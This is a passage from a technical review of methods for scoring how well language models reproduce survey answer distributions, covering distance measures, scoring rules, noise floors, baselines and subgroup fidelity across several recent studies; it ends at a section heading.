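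Total variation works for unordered options. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) describes it as the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. For the truth and model Q, one such event is "answers 4", which has a probability of 50% among people and zero for the model. On an ordered scale, however, total variation counts near misses as much as distant ones. If everyone in a country strongly agrees with a statement, a model that always answers "agree" has a distance of 1, the same as a model that always answers "strongly disagree". *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the Earth Mover's Distance on agreement scales for this reason.

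Williams et al. and Wedgwood et al. both use the Earth Mover's Distance for ordered questions and total variation for unordered ones. Total variation is the special case of the Earth Mover's Distance in which every option is equally far from every other. But for the same pair of distributions, total variation is always at least as large as the Earth Mover's Distance, so a benchmark with many unordered questions will tend to show larger average distances. It is safer to report results for the two kinds of question separately.

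### Kullback–Leibler and Jensen–Shannon

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which Cao and colleagues used as a training loss, ignores the order of the options. Its value also depends on its direction. Their loss ran from people to model, and swapping the two distributions in the formula gives the divergence from model to people. Suppose a country splits 90 to 10 on a yes-or-no question, and one model answers 99 to 1 and another 70 to 30. From people to model, the second model is closer (0.116 against 0.145). From model to people, the first is closer (0.071 against 0.154). The people-to-model direction mainly penalizes giving too little probability to answers that people give, while the other mainly penalizes giving too much to answers that people rarely give. Because the direction can change which model is closer, a paper that reports "the KL divergence" without stating it is incomplete.

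The other difficulty is that the divergence from people to model is infinite if even one person in a survey chose an option to which the model gives zero probability. Researchers usually replace the zero with a small number, but then the result depends on that number. Q's divergence from the truth is 1.61 if its zero for answer 4 is replaced with 0.01, and 3.91 if it is replaced with 0.0001.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids infinities. It averages the Kullback–Leibler divergences from the human distribution $H$ and the model's distribution $M$ to their midpoint, $Z = \frac{1}{2}(H + M)$:

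$$\mathrm{JS}(H, M) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(H \,\|\, Z) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(M \,\|\, Z)$$

This measure gives the same value whichever distribution comes first and has a fixed maximum, which is why *Reading Between the Tokens* (2026) uses its square root for traits without an order, such as gender. It ignores the order of answers, and it reaches its maximum whenever two distributions have no answers in common, even if those answers are close.

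Published figures are also hard to compare. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) points out that some papers report the Jensen–Shannon divergence and others its square root, the Jensen–Shannon distance. Papers also differ in whether they use natural or base-2 logarithms. For model Q, the divergence is 0.22 with natural logarithms and 0.31 with base 2, and the distance is 0.46 and 0.56 respectively.

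Measures can disagree even more when an answer is rare. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) reports the Jensen–Shannon divergence alongside the chi-square divergence, which divides each squared difference by the share in one of the two distributions. If 1% of people say yes and a model says yes 10% of the time, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.03, while the chi-square divergence, with the human shares as the divisor, is 0.82.

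### Rank correlation

Sometimes the evaluator cares only about order, such as which of several policies is most popular or which country is most religious. Spearman's rank correlation ranks the items once by the human figures and once by the model's. If no items tie and $d_i$ is the difference between item $i$'s two ranks, then for $n$ items

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Rank correlation ignores both level and spread, so it can't show that a model represents anyone's level of support. If four policies have 80%, 70%, 60% and 50% support and the model estimates 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, the correlation is a perfect 1. Rank correlation can also exaggerate small errors. If real support is 61%, 60%, 59% and 58% and the model estimates 58%, 59%, 60% and 61%, the correlation is −1, although the model is never more than three points off. The measure suits a researcher who wants to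 choose among questions before a survey, provided the questions differ by more than the survey's sampling error.

### Why closeness to individuals favours the middle

Another common method takes a single answer from the model instead of a response distribution, measures its distance from each person's answer, and averages the distances. The answer with the lowest average distance is the median, which is 3 in group A. Moving the model's answer from 2 to 3 brings it one step closer to 70% of the group and one step farther from 30%, but moving it from 3 to 4 would bring it closer to only 40% and farther from 60%.

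In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) explains that forecasters who know the error measure can work out which single number will score best. *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss* (2021) gives the two standard cases, the median for absolute error and the mean for squared error. When the measure counts exact matches, the best choice is the most common answer. An evaluator who wants one number from a model should therefore specify which summary it should be and score it with the matching measure.

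Wightman and colleagues' score is of this kind, since it compares a model's most common answer with every respondent's answer. If a country's people are split evenly among answers 1 to 4, a model that always answers 2 would score 0.75. A model that drew its answers in the country's proportions would average 0.69 if the evaluator scored each draw separately. The score also depends on how much a group's members disagree. If a model answers 3 on a five-point question, a group whose members all answer 3 scores 1, while a group split evenly between 1 and 5 scores 0.6, and no other single answer would score higher for that group. Some of the gaps between social groups could therefore reflect how divided the groups are.

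The Earth Mover's Distance has the same property whenever the model gives only one answer, because it then equals the average distance from that answer to individuals' answers, divided by the length of the scale.

Huang and Lee (2026), in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, show how far measures can diverge in practice. Three models predicted the vaccine attitudes of 340 Americans from six traits, including party, age and religion. On whether vaccines are safe, Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first by weighted kappa, last by average absolute error and second by Earth Mover's Distance. Quadratic-weighted kappa, a common measure of agreement, is

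$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\text{mean squared error}}{\text{mean squared error expected if predictions and people were paired at random}}$$

More varied predictions increase the fraction's denominator, so kappa can improve even when error doesn't fall. Claude's predictions had 1.64 times the variance of people's answers. Huang and Lee also compared prompts, and in 8 of the 23 comparisons where kappa rose, mean squared error rose too. In one of those eight, Claude's response distribution moved farther from the human one, so an evaluator who tuned the prompt by kappa alone would have made the simulated population worse.

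### Proper scoring rules

An evaluator can avoid rewarding the median or the most common answer by asking the model for probabilities and grading those. A scoring rule is strictly proper, as *Beyond Sharpening* (2026) defines it, if a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the true probabilities. The best-known example is the Brier loss. If the model gives option $k$ a probability of $q_k$, and $y_k$ is 1 for the option the person chose and 0 for the others, then

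$$\text{Brier loss} = \sum_k (q_k - y_k)^2$$

A lower loss is better. If a person in group A answers 4, a model that reports the group's true proportions has a loss of $0.1^2 + 0.2^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.6^2 = 0.50$. If the person answers 1, the loss is 1.10. The table gives the averages over the group for three predictions. The accuracy column assumes the model draws its answers from the probabilities it reports.

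| Prediction for everyone in group A | Accuracy | Brier loss | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true proportions | 30% | 0.70 | 1.28 |
| 25% for each option | 25% | 0.75 | 1.39 |
| Certain that the answer is 4 | 40% | 1.20 | infinite |

A model that puts all its probability on the most common answer gets the best accuracy and the worst Brier loss. Even a model that spreads its probability evenly across the answers, using no information about the population, gets a better Brier loss.

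A loss of 0.70 may look poor for a perfect forecast, but most of a Brier loss usually comes from the people rather than the model. If $p_k$ is the true share for option $k$, the expected loss is

$$\Big(1 - \sum_k p_k^2\Big) + \sum_k (q_k - p_k)^2$$

The first part measures how much people disagree and is the same for every model (0.70 in group A). The second part is the model's own error, which is 0 for a model that predicts the true proportions and 0.50 for one that predicts 4 with certainty. An evaluator can therefore compare two models on the same people, but shouldn't conclude from a higher loss in one group that the model represents that group less well, because the group may be more divided.

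Log loss, the other standard choice, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual answer. Its expected value is the smallest possible loss plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence from people to model. It penalizes confident mistakes much more than the Brier loss does. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives the example of a forecaster who is 99% sure of something false, for a log loss of 4.6 and a Brier penalty of 0.98. The Brier loss is more practical for surveys because it penalizes a model less for occasionally giving an answer zero probability.

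Neither rule accounts for the order of the options. For ordered options, the ranked probability score applies the same squared differences to running totals, and is also proper. In group A it gives 0.54 for the true proportions, 0.80 for certainty about 3 and 1.00 for certainty about 4, so the closer of the two wrong predictions gets a smaller penalty.

Some versions of the Brier loss, including the one in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), divide by the number of options, so with four options a loss of 0.70 becomes 0.175. If the evaluator estimates the model's probabilities by asking it the same question a few times, the randomness of those runs adds to the loss. With ten runs, the perfect model for group A would average 0.77.

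### The noise floor

The noise floor, which the SubPOP results included, depends on the size of the human sample and on the measure. For total variation, Rennard and Xypolopoulos use the approximation

$$E[\mathrm{TV}] \approx \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi n}}\,\sum_k \sqrt{p_k(1-p_k)}$$

where $n$ is the number of respondents. With four equally common options, each square root in the sum is 0.433, and the whole expression comes to $0.69/\sqrt{n}$. The same reasoning, applied to running totals, gives $0.36/\sqrt{n}$ for the Earth Mover's Distance.

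| Respondents | Floor, total variation | Floor, Earth Mover's Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| 50 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

Halving the floor takes four times as many respondents. The floor is higher when there are more answer options, reaching 0.17 for 50 respondents and ten equally common answers, and lower when opinion is lopsided. It rises by about 40% if the evaluator estimates the model's distribution from as many runs as there are respondents instead of reading its probabilities. Each distance measure needs its own calculation, and Kamath, Orlitsky and colleagues (2015) derive separate bounds for several of them in *On Learning Distributions from their Samples*.

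Ignoring the noise floor can produce false findings. In Rennard and Xypolopoulos's raw results, models did worst on people with unusual combinations of traits, such as Republican atheists, which fits the common belief that models struggle with people who defy stereotypes. But such people are rare, so their survey cells are small and noisy. Sampling noise accounted for 0.099 of the total variation distance of 0.277 for Republican atheists. The remaining 0.178 was below the average for typical groups, and the apparent weakness disappeared across the data after correcting for noise.

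The easiest way to limit sampling error in the human distributions is to use every human answer available. *When Synthetic Users Fail* simulated only about 100 respondents per question but estimated the human distributions from the full surveys. When small groups are unavoidable, evaluators can account for the uncertainty when ranking them. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* identifies the worst-represented groups by the lower end of each distance's 95% confidence interval, so that a group of 15 people doesn't top the list by chance.

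Hong and colleagues replace the distance with a significance test. They pool the human and model answers, split them at random into two sets of the original sizes, and repeat this many times. If the real difference is larger than almost all the shuffled ones, it is unlikely to be due to chance. They tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, now obsolete, on 498 contentious questions from OpinionQA, and it failed the test on at least 75% of them for every group.

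The test can detect a difference but doesn't show whether it is large enough to matter. With 50 respondents, a total variation distance of 0.05 is well within the noise. With 50,000 respondents and as many model answers, the same distance would be overwhelming evidence of a mismatch, even if it were too small to matter. A model can also pass the test for a small group because the survey interviewed too few of its members to detect an error. Reporting the distance alongside its noise floor is more informative than a verdict of "misaligned".

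### Split-half ceilings and bias correction

A formula for the floor assumes simple random sampling, which real surveys rarely achieve. The evaluator can instead estimate the noise from the data by dividing the respondents at random into two halves and measuring the distance between them. Since both halves come from the same population, any distance is noise. It is about twice the floor for the full sample, because each half has only half the people and the comparison involves two noisy estimates instead of one. When Rennard and Xypolopoulos did this with Pew data, the result was within 2% of the formula.

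For correlations, split halves give a ceiling instead of a floor. If the two halves correlate at $r$, the Spearman–Brown formula estimates the reliability of the full sample, and its square root is the highest correlation that a perfect model could be expected to reach:

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{2r}{1+r}, \qquad \text{ceiling} = \sqrt{\text{reliability}}$$

*Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) shows how much the ceiling depends on the measure used to rank questions. When the researchers ranked questions by average answer, the halves correlated at 0.98, which gives a ceiling of 0.99. When they ranked questions by the size of the gap between ideological groups, the halves correlated at only 0.35, which gives a ceiling of 0.72. A model's correlation of 0.6 would be mediocre in the first case and good in the second.

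On ideological gaps, one of the models in that study correlated with half the respondents at 0.47, which was higher than the correlation between the two halves. This doesn't mean that the model predicted the population better than a survey of it would. Both halves contain sampling noise, while the model's prediction has none of its own. The raw correlation between the halves is therefore too low to use as the upper limit for a model's score.

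Noise also makes real groups look more different than they are. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) reports an average ceiling of 0.90, which means that about a fifth of the variance between societies' averages was sampling noise. A model that reproduced the true differences would therefore appear to understate them. The study corrects for this using the covariance between the two half-samples. Chance errors in one half are unrelated to those in the other, so only real differences between societies contribute to the covariance.

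For distances, the obvious correction is to subtract the noise floor from the result. This works only roughly. When a model's error is large, noise in the survey makes it look smaller about as often as larger, and subtracting the full floor removes too much. The squared distance has a cleaner correction. If $\hat{p}$ is the sample's distribution, $p$ the population's and $q$ the model's, then

$$E\sum_k(\hat{p}_k - q_k)^2 = \sum_k (p_k - q_k)^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_k p_k(1-p_k)$$

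The last term is pure noise, which the evaluator can estimate from the sample and subtract. Rennard and Xypolopoulos used a version of this correction to compare groups defined by one, two and three traits, whose samples shrink with each added trait. The corrected squared distance is the better choice for any comparison between large and small groups, although squared distances ignore the order of the categories and are harder to explain to readers.

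### Baselines

A distance of 0.20 means little until we know what a model with no relevant knowledge would score. The simplest baseline gives every option the same probability. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) showed that comparison with this baseline can seriously weaken a claim that a model represents a population. The researchers gave 43 models, the most capable of which was GPT-4, 25 questions on topics such as sex, health insurance and employment. The questions came from the American Community Survey, a large survey by the US Census Bureau. The models tended to favour whichever option was labelled A, so the researchers averaged their answers over different orders of the options.

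After this adjustment, every model was closer on average to the uniform answer than to the population of the United States or of any state. GPT-4 came closest to the human data, but only 6 of its 25 answers were nearer to the census than to uniform. The models also appeared to best represent the groups whose answers were most evenly spread. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found the same pattern in OpinionQA, where people with low incomes and moderate politics had relatively even answers and people over 65 had relatively uneven ones. Some of the differences between groups that Santurkar and colleagues had reported may therefore simply reflect how evenly each group's answers were spread.

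All 43 models are obsolete, so we can learn little about current ones from the result. The result may also depend partly on the measure, which was the Kullback–Leibler divergence from model to people. Suppose 97% of people answer no to a question, and a model answers no 80% of the time. The model is then closer to the uniform answer (0.19) than to the people (0.23) by that divergence, but closer to the people (0.17 against 0.30) by total variation. The choice of measure makes little difference for models whose answers were almost uniform, but it could change the count for GPT-4. The lesson about baselines holds with either measure, because an evaluator who looked only at which group was closest would have missed that no group was close.

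The uniform answer is easy to beat, but the pooled survey answer, which gives every group the distribution of the whole sample, is much harder, as in the noodle experiment that Moon and colleagues used. In *Population Fidelity*, the pooled answer matched or outdid the models in 157 of 164 comparisons.

For predictions about individuals, a fair baseline is an ordinary statistical model with the same information. Huang and Lee used an ordered logit, a standard regression for ordered answers, with the same six traits they gave the language models. Its average error was smaller than the language models' in five of six comparisons and equal in the sixth. This suggests that a researcher who already has a few hundred answers may not need a language model to predict the rest. Because the regression was fitted to other respondents' answers to the same questions, the results don't show whether it would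 also do better on a question nobody has asked before.

When the target is how answers to different questions are related, the baseline has to include those relationships. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) uses a Gaussian copula, a statistical method that generates artificial respondents whose answers have roughly the same distributions and correlations as real people's. If a language model doesn't match real people's answers more closely than the copula does, it has added nothing to what the human data already contained.

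With both a baseline and a floor, an evaluator can report how much of the possible improvement a model achieves:

$$\text{share of the gap closed} = \frac{d_{\text{baseline}} - d_{\text{model}}}{d_{\text{baseline}} - d_{\text{floor}}}$$

*LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) shows why baselines help in interpreting a distance, although it compares labels for texts rather than survey answers. Two sets of human labels differed by a total variation distance of 0.45, and randomised labels were 0.75 away from the human ones. Labels from a group of models were 0.49 away from the human ones, which would look poor without those baselines. If we take 0.45 as the floor, the models closed 87% of the gap from randomised labels.

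### Choosing a measure

The table pairs each target with a measure for each type of question and a baseline that a useful model should beat.

| Target | Ordered options | Unordered options | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| National mean | Difference in means, as a share of the scale | No mean exists; compare the full distribution | Average of all countries |
| Full national distribution | Earth Mover's Distance, with the difference in means alongside | Total variation | Pooled distribution of all countries |
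| Subgroup distributions | Earth Mover's Distance, with a noise floor for each cell | Total variation, with a noise floor for each cell | National distribution |
| Order of countries, groups or questions | Rank correlation of means, with a split-half ceiling | Rank correlation of the share choosing one option, with a split-half ceiling | Shuffled order |
| Individuals, when the model gives probabilities | Ranked probability score | Brier loss | Subgroup distribution, or a regression on the same traits |
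| Individuals, when the model gives one answer | Average absolute error | Share of exact matches | Median answer if ordered, most common answer if not |

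## Whether a good match for the whole carries over to its parts

Most evaluators score a model against the whole population, where survey samples are largest. Arithmetic partly determines how much they can infer from that score about groups such as women, farmers or Muslims.

### What the arithmetic guarantees

Suppose group $g$ makes up a share $\pi_g$ of a population. Its members answer a question in the proportions $s_g$, and a model steered towards the group answers in the proportions $m_g$. The pooled distributions are weighted sums:

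$$\bar{s} = \sum_g \pi_g s_g, \qquad \bar{m} = \sum_g \pi_g m_g$$

If the model matches every group exactly, the two sums are identical, so it also matches the pooled distribution. Any model that matches the pooled distribution has the right mean. Neither implication holds in reverse. In the invented country of groups A and B, the model that only answers 2 or 3 had the right mean but the wrong distribution, and a model with the right pooled distribution can still be wrong about both groups.

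The first guarantee also requires the groups to have the right weights. If group A makes up 70% of a simulated panel instead of half, the panel's overall distribution is (0.19, 0.23, 0.27, 0.31), with a mean of 2.7 instead of 2.5, even when the answers within each group are perfect.

For models that are only roughly right, the triangle inequality gives a weaker result. The pooled error on each answer option is the weighted sum of the groups' errors, and the absolute value of a sum is never larger than the sum of the absolute values. The same is true of the running totals in the Earth Mover's Distance, so for that measure and for total variation,

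$$d(\bar{m}, \bar{s}) \le \sum_g \pi_g \, d(m_g, s_g)$$

The pooled error never exceeds the average subgroup error. A model with a pooled error of 0.20 must be wrong by at least 0.20 about some group, so a bad pooled score proves that at least one subgroup score is bad too. A good pooled score proves much less, because the groups' errors can cancel:

| Answers the model gives | Pooled EMD | Average subgroup EMD |
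|---|---|---|
| Each group's own | 0 | 0 |
| The pooled answers, to both groups | 0 | 0.17 |
| A's answers for B, and B's for A | 0 | 0.33 |
| A's answers, to both groups | 0.17 | 0.17 |

An error of 0.02 about a 95% majority can cancel an error of 0.38 about the remaining 5%.

An overall survey result can reveal little about a group within the sample. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) rates an estimate by the number of interviews that would be equally accurate. Using the overall result as the estimate for a group was as accurate as interviewing 11 of its members when the groups were defined by party, and 36 for a set of 20 groups in the General Social Survey. A poll of 11 people has a margin of error of about 30 percentage points. For this reason, *When Synthetic Users Fail* recommends separate scores for individuals, the whole sample and subgroups.

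### Machine bias

In *Machine Bias. How Do Generative Language Models Answer Opinion Polls?*, Boelaert, Coavoux and colleagues (2025) examined how often real models match a whole population but get its subgroups wrong. They used four World Values Survey questions, on happiness, left–right position, religious attendance and trust in other people. The data came from three waves of the survey from 1995 to 2018 in Australia, Germany, Mexico, Russia and the United States.

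They sorted almost 27,000 respondents by country, wave, sex, age, education, employment and marital status, and merged rare combinations until every cell had at least 20 people. This left 687 cells, or 639 for the left–right question. Each prompt was a mock interview in which the respondent stated one trait after another, and the model completed the final answer.

Most of the predictions were mediocre or worse by the researchers' own standards. They were less accurate than a simple linear model based on the same traits and only slightly better than shuffled survey answers.

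The models hardly distinguished between cells. In Mixtral-8x7B's answers about happiness, the median distance between two cells was 0.033, compared with 0.115 in the survey. Its errors therefore depended mainly on how far each cell's survey answers were from the model's average answer. In the best cases, that distance explained 93% to 95% of the variation in a model's errors. Mixtral's overall distribution on happiness was 0.031 from the survey's, but its average error across the cells was about three times as large.

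If a model answers "quite happy" for everyone, it will be accurate about groups whose members are mostly quite happy. Its standard answer to another question may suit entirely different groups. In the study's preprint, Boelaert and colleagues call this "machine bias", a strong bias on each topic that varies randomly from one topic to the next. They contrast it with two older views, that models represent people well and that models consistently favour certain social groups.

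Newer models also differ in whom they misjudge. When Huang and Lee asked about vaccine safety, six personal traits explained 28% of the variation in Claude Sonnet 4.6's errors but only 7% in GPT-5.4-mini's, and the two models erred in opposite directions. But all three models in the study were less accurate for Republicans than for Democrats.

### Accuracy, adaptability and structure

A model can fail its subgroups by making them too alike, by making them too different, or by giving the right amount of difference to the wrong groups. In *Population Fidelity*, published in September 2026, da Silva, Lukk and colleagues reused the machine-bias design and separated these failures. For $n$ cells with survey distributions $s_i$ and model distributions $m_i$, accuracy is

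$$S_{\text{acc}} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{EMD}(s_i, m_i)$$

Adaptability compares how far apart the cells are in the model's answers and in the survey:

$$A = \frac{\text{median}_{i<j}\,\mathrm{EMD}(m_i, m_j)}{\text{median}_{i<j}\,\mathrm{EMD}(s_i, s_j)}, \qquad S_{\text{adapt}} = \min(A, 1/A)$$

A model with half the real variation gets the same adaptability score as one with twice the real variation. Structure is high if the pairs of cells that are far apart in the survey are also far apart in the model's answers. It is the Spearman rank correlation $\rho$ between the two lists of pairwise distances, with negative values set to zero:

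$$S_{\text{struct}} = \max(0, \rho)$$

The Population Fidelity Score is the geometric mean of the three, so a zero on any one of them makes the whole score zero:

$$\mathrm{PFS} = (S_{\text{acc}} \cdot S_{\text{adapt}} \cdot S_{\text{struct}})^{1/3}$$

Da Silva and colleagues report the match for the whole separately as "center alignment", which is 1 minus the distance between the average survey cell and the average model cell. Every cell counts equally, so the survey average differs somewhat from the population's weighted distribution.

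They illustrate the measures with three equally large groups whose average positions on a scale from 0 to 10 are 4, 5 and 6. Each of these models reproduces the pooled distribution exactly:

| Model | Accuracy | Adaptability | Structure | PFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives every group the pooled answers | 0.93 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Exaggerates the differences | 0.93 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.82 |
| Swaps the groups at 5 and 6 | 0.93 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

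The score can stay high when a model reverses the order of groups, because distances do not record direction. If a model swaps the groups at 4 and 6 instead, every pairwise distance stays the same. Adaptability and structure are both perfect, accuracy is 0.87, and the PFS is 0.95, although the model has attributed each end group's views to the other. An evaluator should therefore also check whether the group that gives the higher answers in the population also does so in the model.

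### Results for 164 combinations

Da Silva and colleagues tested six open models with about 2 to 31 billion parameters, each in its original form and after two kinds of cultural training. They added GPT-5.6 Terra and two sets of answers from the older Mixtral. With four questions and up to two ways of obtaining answers, this gave 164 combinations.

Median accuracy was 0.83 and median structure was 0.06. Structure was the lowest of the three components in 159 combinations, and accuracy never was.

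An accuracy of 0.83 is worse than giving every cell the pooled survey answer, which scored between 0.85 and 0.92, depending on the question. The pooled answer matched or beat the model in 157 combinations, and in 52 of those the model's average error was more than twice as large. However, the pooled answer has a PFS of zero because it contains no differences between groups.

Boelaert and colleagues emphasised that models vary their answers too little. That was usually true here too. In 43 of the 52 combinations with unmodified models other than Mixtral, the cells differed from each other less than in the survey. In the other nine they differed more, but only one of these had a structure correlation above 0.1, so a model's answers can vary strongly with a person's traits and still get the differences between groups wrong.

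A good match to a subgroup's center was also weak evidence about the people in it. Among students, for example, median center alignment was within 0.01 of the figure for all cells, but median PFS was 0.143, compared with 0.254 overall. The student PFS is uncertain because there were few student cells.

### How much of the failure is noise

The 26,981 respondents average about 39 per cell, few enough for sampling noise to matter. Two cells of that size drawn from groups with identical opinions would differ by about 0.08 by chance on a question with four equally common answers, and by somewhat less if most people agreed. The median distance between cells on happiness was 0.115, so much of it may be noise, and no model could predict which cells look far apart by chance.

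We therefore shouldn't judge a structure score of 0.06 against a perfect 1, because without a split-half ceiling we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the models.

Noise in the survey can also make a good model appear to understate differences, especially when evaluators use its token probabilities, which have no sampling noise. Qwen3-VL-2B's adaptability ratio on happiness was 0.70 with token probabilities and 0.91 with sampled answers, probably in part because of sampling noise.

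Some of the failures are too large for sampling noise to explain. GPT-5.6 Terra had a PFS of 0.726 on religious attendance. No model's accuracy on that question exceeded 0.84 with sampled answers, so Terra's structure score must have been at least 0.45. Several other models scored zero on the same question. The comparison with the pooled answer is also fairly reliable, because both predictions are scored against the same noisy cells.

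The study covers only five countries and four questions, with English prompts and broad categories such as "low", "middle" and "high" education. The combined score also depends heavily on how its three components are averaged. The mean score is 0.243 with a geometric mean and 0.451 with an ordinary average. But structure remained the lowest component in at least 156 combinations under every alternative formula the researchers tried.

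Sampling noise is a much smaller problem when the parts are whole countries. In *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini, in the languages of each country's survey, whether acts such as divorce and tax evasion can be justified, and compared its answers with the national averages. The model placed Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic countries closer to the rest of the world than they really are, but it barely changed the distances within each group.

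The distortion also varied by topic. GPT-4o-mini's answers condemned bribery and tax evasion to almost the same degree in every country, but its answers on political violence varied more between countries than people's did. A single figure for variation would average these opposite errors together. The model is old and small, so the result shows what can go wrong rather than how current models behave.

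### Training that improves the centre

Training a model towards a country might improve its match to the country as a whole but not to the country's parts, or the reverse. Da Silva and colleagues tested this with the approach of CultureLLM, a 2024 method that trains a model on a country's typical answers to survey questions. They trained the six open models towards Mexico and, separately, towards Germany. The training used 50 survey questions and many paraphrases of them, with one target answer for each, and excluded the four test questions.

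Each figure below comes from 48 comparisons between a trained model and its original, using only cells from the target country.

| | Mexico | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Mean change in center alignment | +0.038 | −0.084 |
| Mean change in PFS | −0.010 | −0.021 |
| Median adaptability score, before and after | 0.616, 0.421 | 0.754, 0.496 |
| Comparisons in which PFS rose | 18 of 48 | 18 of 48 |

An evaluator who looked only at the Mexican centre would conclude that the training had worked. The PFS fell by 0.010, which is too little to call a decline because the margin of error for a single comparison in Mexico was about 0.11 across repeated runs. But there is no sign that the models learned how Mexicans differ from one another, which is unsurprising because one typical answer per question contains no information about those differences.

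Training on richer data gave mixed results. On Qwen3-VL-2B, the median PFS rose from 0.259 to 0.330 after training on national distributions with the method of Cao and colleagues, but fell to 0.167 after training on SubPOP's subgroup distributions. Neither result is a clean test, because the national data included the happiness and trust questions for four of the five countries, and SubPOP covers only American groups, so what the model learned had to transfer to people elsewhere.

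Training a model on the groups it represents worst can also change which groups those are. In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, Czolgowski and Iyasele asked models how important God is in the lives of people in 63 groups from China, Slovakia and the United States. They then trained Bielik-11B, a Polish model, on the answers that its five worst-represented groups gave to other questions. The training cut the model's error by 16.8%, and the model represented all five groups better. Afterwards, the worst-represented groups were elderly Chinese people instead of elderly Americans.

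Some turnover among the five worst groups is inevitable, because other groups take their place when the original five improve. But after comparing results by country for just one question, Czolgowski and Iyasele concluded that the training had redistributed the bias rather than removed it.

### Good answers to single questions, poor links between them

Individual questions are also parts of the whole, and a population's answers to them are related. A model could match the distribution of answers to each question and still get those relationships wrong.

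Williams and colleagues tested this with two ways of steering Phi-3 Mini, a small model: persona prompts and OpinionGPT, a version of the model with a separate set of trained weights for each group. OpinionGPT's training data came from Reddit forums where people ask questions of Germans, women, conservatives and others.

On single questions, the fine-tuned OpinionGPT came closer than persona prompts did to the survey distributions of eight of the ten groups, and it improved on the unsteered model for all ten. Persona prompts narrowed the range of answers and often produced a single stereotypical response. OpinionGPT often overstated how much a group's members disagree.

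The ranking changed when the researchers compared correlations between questions, which they calculated across the averages of the ten groups. They also grouped the questions into 12 topics and repeated the comparison. The figures show how well each set of correlations matched the human pattern:

| | Between questions | Between topics |
|---|---|---|
| OpinionGPT | 0.090 | −0.018 |
| Persona prompts | 0.158 | 0.240 |
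| Survey averages, shuffled | −0.004 | 0.001 |
| One half of the survey sample against the other | 0.999 | 0.997 |

The advantage of persona prompts is less clear than it appears in the table. They reproduced the pattern of correlations between questions slightly better than OpinionGPT did, but the sizes of those correlations were farther from the human ones, with a typical error of 0.679 against OpinionGPT's 0.638.

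Williams and colleagues suggest that OpinionGPT's separately trained weights may diverge, while a prompted model draws on one shared representation of all the groups, but they did not test this explanation. The experiment used only one small base model, so it can't establish that prompting generally preserves relationships better than fine-tuning. It does show that a method can improve the answers to single questions without making the relationships between those answers realistic.

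### Whether stronger models do better

The best recent evidence on group differences comes from *Necessary for What?* (Wang, Shan and Ku, 2026), which used a 2019 Pew survey on economic inequality with 1,000 respondents and 63 questions. Eleven open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters received 15 of each respondent's personal traits, such as religion and income, along with the respondent's answers to eight other questions, and predicted the remaining answers.

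To keep out noise, Wang and colleagues counted only the 1,281 differences between groups that were at least five percentage points and statistically distinguishable from zero. The median model reproduced 41.8% of them, typically at about a fifth of their real size. Selecting large differences slightly exaggerates their size, but this can't explain much of the shortfall. An ordinary regression with the same information reproduced 82% of the differences at about three-quarters of their size, but it had been trained on other people's answers to the same questions.

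In each of five model families, the larger version reproduced more of the differences than the smaller one, by 6 to 18 percentage points. The best models, including those available only through a company's servers, reproduced about 60% of them.

The median model reproduced 76% of differences in people's circumstances, such as savings and debts, but only 22% of differences in attitudes. Models sometimes got the direction of a difference wrong. Roman Catholics were 34 percentage points more likely than atheists to say that the federal government has no responsibility for retirement income, yet seven of the 11 models had atheists as more likely to say so. A score based only on distances can miss this kind of reversal.

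Wang and colleagues also gave models the traits of a randomly chosen respondent instead of the right one. In a version without earlier answers, the wrong person's traits improved estimates for the whole population by 8 to 10 percentage points, as much as the right person's did. But the right traits reproduced 40% of the group differences, while the wrong ones reproduced about 1%. Shuffling preserves the overall mix of traits, so estimates for the whole population can remain as accurate even though the traits no longer match the people who gave the answers.

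*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* reports a more encouraging result. Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 had a success rate of about 80% at predicting the direction of group differences, with a prediction of no difference counted as half right. The two models predicted no difference, giving exactly the national figure, in 14% to 20% of cases. When they did predict a difference, the direction was right almost nine times in ten. This was an easier task, because the prompt supplied the national figure and the models didn't have to get the size of the difference right.

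To settle whether the strongest models recover group structure, researchers would need a survey with far larger cells, conducted after the models were trained so that they could not have memorised the results. With 400 people per cell, two cells with the same underlying distribution would differ by chance by only about 0.03 on the four-option question, compared with 0.08 for cells of 39. Researchers could then compare each model's structure score with a split-half ceiling, check the direction and size of the differences, and report attitudes separately from circumstances.

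They would also need to repeat the test with shuffled traits and compare the models with both the pooled answer and a regression. If a model came close to the ceiling on attitudes, but no longer did so when the traits were shuffled, it would have recovered real group structure. If the ceiling were high and the strongest models still scored near 0.06, small cells could no longer explain the low scores.

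## How surveys, weights and prompts change the score

Two evaluators can compare a model with the full distribution of answers in the same country, use the same distance measure, and still get different scores. This is because they may differ in whom they count as part of the country's population, which year's data they use, how they weight respondents, and how they prompt the model.

### Who counts, and when

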